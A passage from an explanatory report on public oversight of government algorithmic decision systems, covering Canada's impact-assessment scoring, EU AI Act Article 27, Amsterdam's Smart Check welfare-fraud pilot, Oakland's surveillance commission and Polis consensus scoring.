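| III, 51–75% | One expert | Notice and a published description | An official | Deputy head |
| IV, 76–100% | Two experts | Notice and a published description | An official | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results and telling people how they can challenge a decision. The table follows the directive's 2023 text. The 2026 questionnaire cites different subsection numbers, so the government has apparently amended the directive since then. A department should check the current appendix before relying on these duties.

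A hypothetical system scores applications for a rent benefit and sends the highest-scoring ones to investigators. In its own assessment, the system gets 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 10 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 28 for its effects and 29 for its data. The raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56 percent, which is Level III. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, just over 79 percent of those available, the system stays at Level III. With 62 points, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw score, which falls to 80.75, or 48 percent, and the system drops to Level II. Because of that one extra point, the department no longer needs an official to make the final decision, a published description of the system or the deputy head's approval.

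Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but an all-or-nothing reduction encourages departments to aim for the threshold. They can reach it without consulting anyone, because consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points and the other 67 are enough. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and gave consultation only 2 of 46 mitigation points. The questions have since improved, but the formula has not changed. The requirement to select the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know an answer is harder to defend, because it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about its risks.

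The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, so their approval is not an outside check. Only Level IV systems require approval from outside the department, by the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet. A system that qualifies for the reduction needs a raw score of about 151 out of 169 to reach Level IV.

Few assessments have reached the public. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the directive was issued. The group's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half concerned the immigration department and that IT departments often ran the early ones. The tiny share of automated tools with a public assessment also suggests a problem, but not every tool without one breaches the directive. The directive covers only systems in production that make or support decisions about clients,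 and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses 1 April 2020 as its cut-off for systems that departments developed or bought.

A published assessment can also lead to very few requirements. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, one system that helps manage Employment Insurance work scored 30 on an older scale. That score put it at Level I, which required no expert review or notice to claimants.

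The Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records that people officials consulted during the directive's third review asked for stronger oversight and a study of whether the existing requirements work. The Treasury Board can already respond to a breach of the directive with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows.

### The European rights assessment

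Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out for most of the stand-alone uses the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, education and policing. Organisations that use systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also do so. Safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt.

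The article, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes marked, prescribes six elements:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups risk
- how people will oversee the system
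- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 itself does not oblige the organisation to publish the full assessment, consult anyone or wait for the regulator's consent. The organisation may rely on an assessment it made for a similar case, or on one by the system's provider, so an agency can take much of its analysis from the company selling the software. Unlike Green's first stage, the article does not require an agency to consider whether the decision suits an algorithm. It also requires only a description of human oversight, where Green would want evidence that the oversight works. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) argues on behalf of IA Ciudadana,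 a coalition of 17 organisations, that the public should take part in these assessments.

No agency has to carry out an assessment yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the European Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own finding that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

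The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, a deadline that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes. A welfare agency that starts using a risk model in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

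The Omnibus also changed the content of Article 27. European data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and the rights assessment was originally meant to complement it. An agency may now cite or copy the relevant parts of its data protection assessment wherever they already meet an Article 27 obligation. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the civil society group EDRi, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, another civil society group, expresses less concern, because agencies must still assess the effect on rights and ECNL had itself recommended cross-references. Cross-references save agencies from writing the same description twice, but an assessment of data processing could easily miss a rule like the Dutch one that made parents repay a whole year's allowance. The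 AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for AI, must write the template, and whether agencies consider such consequences will depend largely on whether it includes separate questions about them.

### When an assessment becomes paperwork

An assessment can meet every formal requirement without affecting the decision. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) divides the assessment process into ten components and describes how each can fail. Three weaknesses stand out in the Canadian and European schemes.

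The agency that wants the system also scores it. In Canada, the agency also chooses its expert reviewers, who may be contractors or employees of another government body. Canadian departments sensibly fill in the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, but they need to publish only the final version, so outsiders don't see it until the system is ready to run. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the government's own reviewers, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, list the timing of publication among the challenges. No score rules a system out. Even a Canadian system with all 169 risk points only moves to the level with the most duties, where the Treasury Board may still approve it.

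A reviewer can look for signs of these weaknesses in the documents. If the agency signed the contract before it dated the first assessment, the assessment probably did not affect the choice. The system's design should have changed between the first and final versions of the assessment; if only the wording differs, nobody acted on the findings. Scores just below a boundary are worth recalculating. Answers of "unknown" also deserve a closer look, as does an assessment that never considers doing without the software. Across a whole government, the most useful figure is how many proposals the assessments have stopped or substantially changed. A low number could mean that agencies drop bad ideas early, but they should then be able to name some that they dropped.

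San José, California, tried to involve outsiders sooner. The city was testing software that finds objects in street images, including tents and vehicles that people live in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes the group's work with the city's privacy office on a process through which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence its scope. The pilot was the right time to ask residents, because the city could still remove tents from the list of objects.

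### Pilots, expiry dates and bans

A staged pilot can produce evidence that a questionnaire cannot. The agency can first run the model on current applications without showing staff the results, while investigators check a random sample that includes applications with low scores. This gives the base rate and the rates of false positives and false negatives without affecting anyone's payment. Staff can then use the model on old files, and only after that on a limited number of live ones. Amsterdam tested Smart Check in a similar way.

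Pilots fail when the agency judges its own results or has never said what result would make it stop. Someone outside the agency should check the results against a threshold set in advance. The rules should also treat a pilot on real claims as actual use. Canada's directive exempts test environments, which is fine for simulations but would leave a serious gap if a department classed a trial on actual claimants as a test.

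The EU offers supervised testing through regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. One of their official purposes is to speed up access to the market, so an agency should not treat a completed test as a finding that it should adopt the system.

A sunset clause ends permission to use a system on a set date unless someone renews it. This suits systems whose accuracy may drift as the population or the law changes. It also requires the agency to present evidence for keeping the system, whereas usually critics have to find evidence against it. Renewal can become automatic once the agency has lost the staff who could do the work by hand. The threat to let permission lapse is credible only if the agency keeps a workable manual procedure, which costs money.

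The AI Act sets expiry dates for certificates, but these mostly don't apply to systems used for government decisions. Certificates for stand-alone high-risk systems last at most four years, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, but only outside assessors issue them. Providers of benefits systems assess their own compliance, so they have no certificate to expire.

Bans are for uses that would be unacceptable even if the system were more accurate. Critics of face recognition, for example, fear that it helps the police follow people, and a system that never made a mistake would do this more effectively. A ban is also simpler to apply than an assessment, since nobody has to weigh evidence case by case. But vendors can design systems to fall outside the ban's definition, and the ban may rule out harmless uses too.

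Legislatures have used bans sparingly. Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked it for red lines on five kinds of AI, including predictive policing and risk assessment in criminal justice. Green notes that the proposal banned some practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, but allowed most of those on the coalition's list, classing them as "high-risk". The Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of bans. The Omnibus added bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material, neither of which concerns how governments decide people's cases.

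## Setting up a public oversight body

An impact assessment or a pilot protects people only if somebody outside the agency can read the results and object. Some governments give this job to an oversight body, a standing group that reviews automated systems and includes members of the public. Its designers must decide who sits on it, when the agency consults it, what it may see, whether it can delay or veto a system, who pays its staff and whether the agency must respond to it. Amsterdam had an advisory body of this kind while building Smart Check, but went ahead with the model against the body's advice.

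### Amsterdam's Participation Council and Smart Check

Dutch law requires cities to involve welfare clients in how they run the welfare system. Amsterdam did this through a Participation Council of up to 15 members. The ordinance that set it up, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), reserved at least a third of the seats for clients and the rest for candidates from organisations that represent them. The council could advise on any welfare policy, whether or not the city had asked, but not on individual cases.

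City staff began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer applicants while catching more applications with serious errors. According to the Pulitzer Center, they projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million annually. In autumn 2021 they presented the plan to the Participation Council. Open Research Amsterdam, a site where the city publishes research, describes a detailed session on the data, the model's parameters, the bias analysis and the effect on staff's work.

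Two more meetings followed, and the members got the team to reduce the number of variables and remove some that could discriminate, including age. But in March 2022 the members wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also argued that processing every applicant's data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, which is the base-rate problem described above.

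The city continued with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said that the whole council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. The members had stopped taking part in the development after six months.

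In May 2022 the team tested its first model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' independent analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

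The team then reweighted the training data, which consisted of 3,400 past investigations. Among the files that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among the files that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The team did not try to correct other differences, and the one between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

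Amsterdam's elected city council did not hear about the project until March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. The pilot may have started later than planned. The municipality's register dates it from April to July, Open Research Amsterdam from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August.

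The pilot ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, and bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It also sent more applicants to investigators, although the city had built it to send fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the training files had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have prevented the excess flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

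Open Research Amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more detailed and deserves more weight, though it relies on tables that the city calculated for them and could not fully reproduce. In both accounts, the deciding factor was that officials could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council endorsed his decision the following April.

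The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. De Koning had wanted another year or so to improve the model.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, made a stronger objection to the cancellation. He pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, accepted that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The two criticisms are compatible, since the city had good reason to drop the model but then did little about the bias the project had uncovered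 in its caseworkers' decisions.

The Participation Council therefore influenced the design but did not stop the city from going ahead. Its warning about discrimination proved right, but the city ended the project because of the pilot's results, 20 months after the council had asked it to stop. Following the advice in 2022 would have kept nearly 1,600 applicants out of the pilot and saved some of the money, but the city might then never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

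### Who sits on the body

People who live under a system notice things that specialists miss or accept. Deloitte and the city's privacy officials approved Smart Check, while welfare clients and their advocates asked whether so few fraudulent applications justified it. Affected people also have a reason to keep attending. The usual objection to including them is that they cannot judge the technical work or that they oppose any enforcement. De Koning's remark about emotion is a version of this, but the council's letter made specific arguments that an official could have answered with figures.

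Experts can read a validation report and recognise when a test is too weak. In Amsterdam, the digital rights researcher Hans de Zwart pointed out that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. But experts often work for the agencies and vendors they would review, and their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much intrusion is acceptable. They are more useful as paid advisers to the body than as a majority of its voting members.

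Choosing members by lot, as citizens' assemblies do, makes it hard for an agency or a campaign group to pack the body. But when a system affects a small minority, a body chosen only by lot may include none of the people affected. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare at the end of 2024, in a city of more than 900,000, so a group of 15 residents drawn by lot would have a roughly even chance of including no recipients. Reserving some seats for affected people and filling the others by lot avoids this.

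Many bodies simply let politicians appoint the members. In Oakland, California, the Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists nine seats, one for each of seven districts, one for the at-large council member and one for the mayor. Appointment connects the commission to elected officials, but they can weaken it by leaving seats empty. Two were vacant in November 2025. The commission needs five members for a quorum, and exactly five attended its June 2026 meeting, so one more absence would have prevented any vote.

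### When the agency consults it

The Participation Council saw Smart Check two years after design had begun, but early enough to change the variables. It gave its advice two months before the first bias test and was no longer involved when the city decided to use the model on real applicants. Because the council was consulted only once, it could not assess both the initial idea and the evidence of how the model performed.

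An agency should consult the body at least three times: before committing money, while the idea is still open; before any test on live cases, when there are results to examine; and when permission to use the system comes up for renewal. To limit delays, the agency can send only consequential systems to the body and agree deadlines with it. The Participation Council had four weeks to give requested advice, with one extension of up to four more, which is short compared with a project that took four years.

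### What it may see

New York City's experience shows how a lack of information can limit an oversight body. In 2017 a council member, James Vacca, proposed that agencies publish the source code of their automated systems. The council instead passed a weaker law that created a task force to recommend rules, and the mayor appointed officials, academics and advocates to it in 2018. The task force had to rely on what agencies chose to disclose. In April 2019 two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the city council that officials had not given the task force the information it needed about the systems in use. The task force's report that November recommended a central structure for managing such systems but did not list the ones the city had.

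The ethics committee of West Midlands Police, in England, had a narrower task than New York's task force, which covered a whole city government, but it had better material to work with. The police force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set it up in 2019 to review the force's data science projects one at a time. Developers bring a proposal, the committee questions them and advises whether to proceed, and the public can read the papers and minutes. This lets the committee comment on a particular model while its developers are still working on it.

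In its best-known intervention, in 2020, the committee unanimously refused to support continuing a project in its existing form. The developers had built a model to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife, then found a coding error that had made it look far more accurate than it was. The error alone might have ended the project, so the committee deserves only part of the credit, and one refusal does not show how often its advice changes anything. Researchers could use the committee's minutes to count the projects it reviewed, the changes it asked for and what the police did next, but they would miss changes that developers made in advance because they expected questions.

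Agencies usually withhold files from a public body because they contain personal data, but Amsterdam found a way to let outsiders test its model without releasing any. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code and documentation but could not legally hand over applicants' records. Instead, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned totals for eight demographic groupings. The tests showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had never checked. An oversight body could work in the same way, although it would have to trust the agency's figures or send someone to watch the tests.

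### Advice, delay or veto

The power to advise is the easiest to grant because elected officials keep the final decision and answer for it. A power to delay gives the public and the press time to react, and makes officials defend the system while they can still change it. A veto is the only power that reliably stops a determined agency, but it lets unelected members overrule officials whom voters can remove. A sensible compromise is to let the body suspend a system and allow only the elected legislature to lift the suspension, by a recorded vote.

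American surveillance ordinances come close to this for new technology. In *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026), a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer explains Oakland's ordinance. A city department that wants a new surveillance technology must first obtain a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission, which cannot block the request, and then get the city council's approval of a policy for using the technology. Every year afterwards, the department must report to the council on how it used the technology and with what results.

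The commission faced its hardest test in 2025, when the Oakland police proposed a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, which sells automated licence-plate readers. These cameras photograph passing cars and store the plates for police to search. The contract would have kept nearly 300 of them and added cameras that can turn and zoom, along with a platform that could connect to residents' and businesses' own cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against the proposal, partly because of the risks of sharing data, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). Two members, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, soon resigned because they thought both the commission and the city council were increasingly emphasising mass surveillance, Local News Matters reports.

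The commission's objection had some effect at first. More than 100 people signed up to speak at the council's public safety committee that November, most of them against the contract, and the committee deadlocked 2–2 (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025). A month later the full council approved the plan 7–1. *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (Local News Matters, 2025) lists only Carroll Fife as opposed; Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, voted yes.

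The council did attach conditions, according to Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, a news aggregator's summary. They include a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits, two-person approval for any new data-sharing, and a new call for bids within 18 months. Critics could reasonably count these as gains. But in August 2026 the Observer reported that the city had still not signed the contract, that nobody had explained why, and that it was probably using the cameras under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. The new cameras had not arrived. It is unclear whether the conditions, which were written for the new contract, apply in the meantime.

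The commission has been much milder recently than in its 2025 vote. In June 2026, it voted 5–0 to give a favourable recommendation to each of six annual reports, covering plate readers, drones, thermal cameras and other tools, according to draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The minutes record no discussion of four of the reports. Each time, the members found that the technology's benefits outweighed its costs and that civil liberties were safe. Minutes from April 2026 use the same formula (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026).

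The commission discussed the plate-reader report and asked the police to show next year whether a new permission to share data on illegal dumping was useful. Police told commissioners they review each outside request for plate data individually. The Observer puts the number of plate captures in 2025 at about 638 million and reports that dozens of outside agencies obtained access through a simple online form. At its next meeting, the commission was due to hear a report on allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had accessed the data unlawfully.

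The June vote does not simply reverse the earlier one, because approving a year's report is a different question from approving an expansion. But a commission that relies on the police department's account of its own searches will tend to find no problems. Elsewhere in the Bay Area, audits of the search records exposed the problems. According to a packet for Berkeley's Police Accountability Board (City of Berkeley, 2026), Berkeley's police audited their own data in July 2025 and found that outside agencies had searched it using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. The packet also describes a city where more than 250 California agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches of data from 30 cameras. That city was evidently Mountain View, whose police chief switched the cameras off in February 2026 and whose council ended the contract three weeks later.

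Other local bodies have had mixed results:

- In Berkeley, the accountability board wrote to the city council about plans to combine plate readers, fixed cameras, drone feeds and residents' video on Flock's platform. The council took no substantive action in March 2026 and moved the matter to June, according to a later supplement from the City of Berkeley (2026).
- In Vallejo, the police oversight commission took up Flock only in October 2026, as Hanson (2026), in *Vallejo Police Oversight Commission mulls Flock surveillance tech*, reported.
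- In El Cerrito, residents were still demanding that Flock take down its cameras after the removal deadline had passed, according to Bailey (2026), in *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*. A contract should therefore say who removes the equipment, by when, and what the vendor pays for being late.

San Francisco shows that an approved policy can also protect an agency from criticism. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reports in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* that the city's police keep plate photographs longer than other Bay Area forces do and say a 2023 ordinance leaves them no choice. The city's supervisors passed that ordinance and could amend it. New safeguards followed in the autumn of 2026, but Sturm (2026) notes in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* that similar laws already in force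 had not prevented questionable searches. The next real opportunity for change is the contract's renewal in February 2027. The strictness of council approval depends on what the council wants, and KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) reports that many of the city's elected officials support the cameras, which they credit with reducing crime.

### Who appoints, pays and can abolish it

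A body can lose its independence through its budget and staffing even if its formal powers never change. Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explains the decision by citing an evaluation which found that the system was not working properly. The proposal dates from 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the city stopped the Smart Check pilot, but the city mentions no connection between the two, and the timing does not establish one. For the next year the city consulted client organisations without an ordinance, until it created an Advisory Council through Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025).

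| | Participation Council, 2015 rules | Advisory Council, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Up to 15 | 6 to 12 |
| Choosing members | The council nominates and the city executive appoints | The executive chooses the first members; later a committee, half of it named by the executive, nominates |
| Chair | A member, or an outsider for meetings with officials | An outsider appointed by the executive |
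| Removing a member | At the council's request | The executive may also act alone for "weighty reasons" |
| Resources | An annual grant and a secretary employed by the city | City staff, who also write up the advice as the members wish |
| Protection from reprisals | The city must ensure that clients suffer no disadvantage for serving | No such article |

Some of these changes are defensible. The city says it wanted to relieve members of administrative work after earlier bodies had struggled, and unpaid clients should not have to spend their evenings on it. But the executive now has more control over the people who advise it. The new rules also bar former members of either council. The stated purpose is to give other people a turn, but the rule excludes everyone who learned from Smart Check. In October 2025 the city opened seats to people whom the executive considers to have relevant experience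 or expertise, while aiming to keep at least six for clients or their representatives (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

The legislature is a better source of funds for the oversight body than the agency being overseen. It can grant a budget for several years and let the body hire its own secretary and technical adviser. The 2015 protection from reprisals is also worth copying, since a welfare client who criticises the welfare office depends on that office for next month's rent.

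### A duty to respond

Amsterdam's executive had to "expressly weigh" the Participation Council's advice, but the ordinance did not require a written answer or set a date for one. The council did have a deadline, and the executive would not consider advice that missed it. The 2025 rules let the executive consider late advice if it chooses, but still do not require it to answer in writing by a set date.

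A duty to respond would require the agency to answer each recommendation in public, with reasons, by a set date. It would cost little and leave the decision with the agency. If the city had been under this duty in March 2022, it would have had to state how many people it expected Smart Check to flag wrongly, and why that was acceptable when about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Journalists and city councillors could then have compared the answer with the pilot's results. They would also have heard about the project a year before the councillors actually did.

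Agencies can satisfy such a duty with standard phrases. One remedy is to bar the agency from starting a live test until it has replied, and to let the oversight body refer any point it considers unanswered to the elected council. Amsterdam already accepts part of this principle in its general rules on participation, which call for explicit choices about how much influence residents will have (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

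### Proposals for stronger bodies

The computing scholar Dan McQuillan has proposed people's councils, in which people affected by machine learning would meet to question its judgements and decide together how to respond. The councils remain a proposal, set out in *People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning* (2018) and later developed in the book *Resisting AI*. They would organise themselves instead of waiting for an agency to invite them. This would make them hard for an agency to capture or abolish, but they would have no legal access to files and no formal way to stop a system, so they would have to rely on publicity, protest and refusal.

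*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes standing groups inside city government. Each would have 12 to 18 voting members, most chosen by lot to match the makeup of the population, with a few seats for interested organisations. City staff could advise but not vote. The city would pay members and provide childcare and translation. Each group would meet every quarter, and also after a cluster of complaints or a change in a system's performance. It would keep a public log of disagreements so that majority views did not erase minority objections. It could recommend that the city pause, revise or retire a system, while a committee of the elected council would authorise the most consequential systems.

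No city has tried this design. Mushkani's evidence for it comes from studies in Montréal where small groups of residents rated pictures of streets. Discussion brought them closer to agreement on some criteria, but not on contested ones such as inclusivity. This finding supports recording disagreement, but it provides little evidence about whether such a group could restrain an agency.

An earlier paper, *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025), goes further and proposes giving outsiders the power to stop software that runs power grids, building heating and traffic lights. An engineer could pause the software for four hours, a designated city official for 72 hours, and a civic board with community members for up to 30 days. Unacceptable harm would be defined in advance, and each system would have a tested fallback to run during a pause.

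Mushkani tested the scheme in simulations with invented data. In one, a shortage forced a power company to cut off 76.5 megawatt-hours of supply. Under the ordinary controller, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 49.7 megawatt-hours, and the override reduced this to 14.2 without changing the total. In a simulated street grid, the median pedestrian's wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while cars were delayed by an average of six seconds more. These results show what a fairer fallback can do, but not that a civic board would use its power well, because no board took part in the simulations. Community organisations and city staff had only rehearsed the procedure in tabletop exercises.

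A reliable fallback is also harder to find in welfare. A traffic light can return to a fixed timetable that engineers have checked, but a benefits office that pauses its risk model returns to decisions by caseworkers. An oversight body with the power to pause a model should therefore also ask for evidence on the manual process, because caseworkers' decisions may be biased too.

### Participation as cover

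Critics of participation fear that it mostly helps agencies. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation collects people's views, changes little, and then presents the consultation as evidence that the public agrees. The organisation may also be using participants' time and knowledge as unpaid labour. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise participation as work and to build lasting relationships in which participants share power.

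Amsterdam's own publicity shows how easily an objection can be presented as a contribution. On a page of participation examples, Open Research Amsterdam credits the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". That sentence gives no hint that the council had asked the city to stop. The site's longer account does report the request, so the city was not hiding it.

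Members who suspect that their participation is making the agency's decisions look more legitimate than they are can leave. The Participation Council did so when it stopped engaging, as did two commissioners in Oakland. Leaving makes the disagreement public and denies the agency their endorsement, but it also means they can no longer scrutinize the agency from inside the process. Nobody from the Participation Council was still examining Smart Check when the reweighted model was ready, and Oakland's commission had lost two of its critics before it found that plate readers safeguard civil liberties.

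Defenders of participation reply that timing and binding power determine whether it is a sham. The cases mostly support them. The Participation Council changed the variables, which it saw before they were final, but it had no power over the decision to run a pilot. Oakland's commission could force a public debate because the police needed its recommendation before they could go to the city council. Binding power is not enough, though, because a body with a veto can still approve everything based on the agency's own reports. Anyone deciding whether to join an oversight body should ask which decisions are still open, what happens if the body rejects a proposal, and whether it may publish its dissent in its own words.

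## Gathering public judgement from large numbers of people

An oversight body of a dozen people can question an agency closely, but it cannot show what thousands of others would accept. Governments have two main ways to gather that wider judgement. In opinion mapping, many people vote on short statements, and software computes where groups agree and differ. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Both can influence policy, although governments have usually kept the right to ignore the results.

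### What to ask the public

The hypothetical fraud model in the discussion of adoption wrongly flagged 1,940 applicants to find 210 serious errors. A statistician can calculate those numbers but has no special authority to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable, whether investigators may look at bank records, or which decisions should always stay with an official.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the case for handing a decision to a democratic process is strongest when the decision burdens other people, they cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Welfare scoring fits this description well, since claimants cannot switch to another welfare office.

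A vote is a poor way to find out whether software applies a statute correctly or how often it makes mistakes, which requires testing. A vote also cannot settle whether an agency treated one person lawfully, because that person is entitled to a decision based on the law and the facts. Some questions that look like matters of value already have a legal answer. For example, no consultation could have made the Dutch childcare model's use of citizenship lawful. Organisers should leave unlawful options out of consultations, and should publish measured error rates before they ask people how many errors are tolerable.

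### How Polis turns votes into a ranking

Polis is the best-known software for opinion mapping. It is open source, so a government can run its own copy, and public bodies in Finland, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have used it. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and traced how the software produced the results. It works in five steps:

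1. The organiser writes some opening statements, typically about 23. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own, up to 140 characters long, but cannot reply to anyone.
2. The software puts the votes in a matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything, and Polis fills each gap with that statement's average vote.
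3. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most. The software uses them as the axes of a map, on which people who voted alike appear close together.
4. A clustering method called k-means divides the map into between two and five groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats.
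5. The software scores each statement by how well it does in every group.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for the score. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of people who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first figure by the second to get the group's agreement rate. The added numbers give a statement with no votes a rate of one half and keep a few votes from producing an extreme rate. The software then multiplies the groups' rates together to get the score.

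Suppose 116 people take part in a consultation on welfare fraud, and the software sorts them into groups of 98 and 18. Everyone votes on two proposals.

| Proposal | Agree in the group of 98 | Agree in the group of 18 | Total in favour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every applicant's bank records | 80 (rate 0.81) | 8 (rate 0.45) | 88 | 0.36 |
| Phone applicants before any home visit | 59 (rate 0.60) | 12 (rate 0.65) | 71 | 0.39 |

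For bank checks, the rates are 81/100 and 9/20, and their product is about 0.36. For the phone call, they are 60/100 and 13/20, and their product is 0.39. The phone call ranks higher, although 17 fewer people support it.

### Whether the score protects minorities

The designers intended this effect. If the 18 people are mostly benefit claimants, they are the people investigators would visit, and a simple count would let the other 98 outvote them on everything. Under the Polis score, even a small group can block a proposal by uniting against it. If none of the 18 supported bank checks, the proposal could score no more than about 0.05, however popular it was with everyone else.

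The Polis score can also favour a small group more than most people would think fair. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 60 supporters spread over a group of 70 people and a group of 30. If 60 percent of each group agrees, the unsmoothed score is 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group agree but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the score rises to 0.43. Polis therefore ranks a proposal that most of the larger group does not support above one that has a majority in both groups.

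This is hard to defend as a general rule, especially because the small group may not be a vulnerable minority. The software groups people by how they voted, so a cluster of 18 could be contractors who hope to sell the agency its next system.

The score also depends on where the software draws the boundaries between groups. Suppose it splits the group of 98 into two groups of 49, with 40 supporters of bank checks in each. That proposal then scores 0.29. If 44 supporters of the phone call are in one half and 15 in the other, its score drops to 0.18. Without anyone changing a vote, the ranking reverses and bank checks come out ahead of the phone call.

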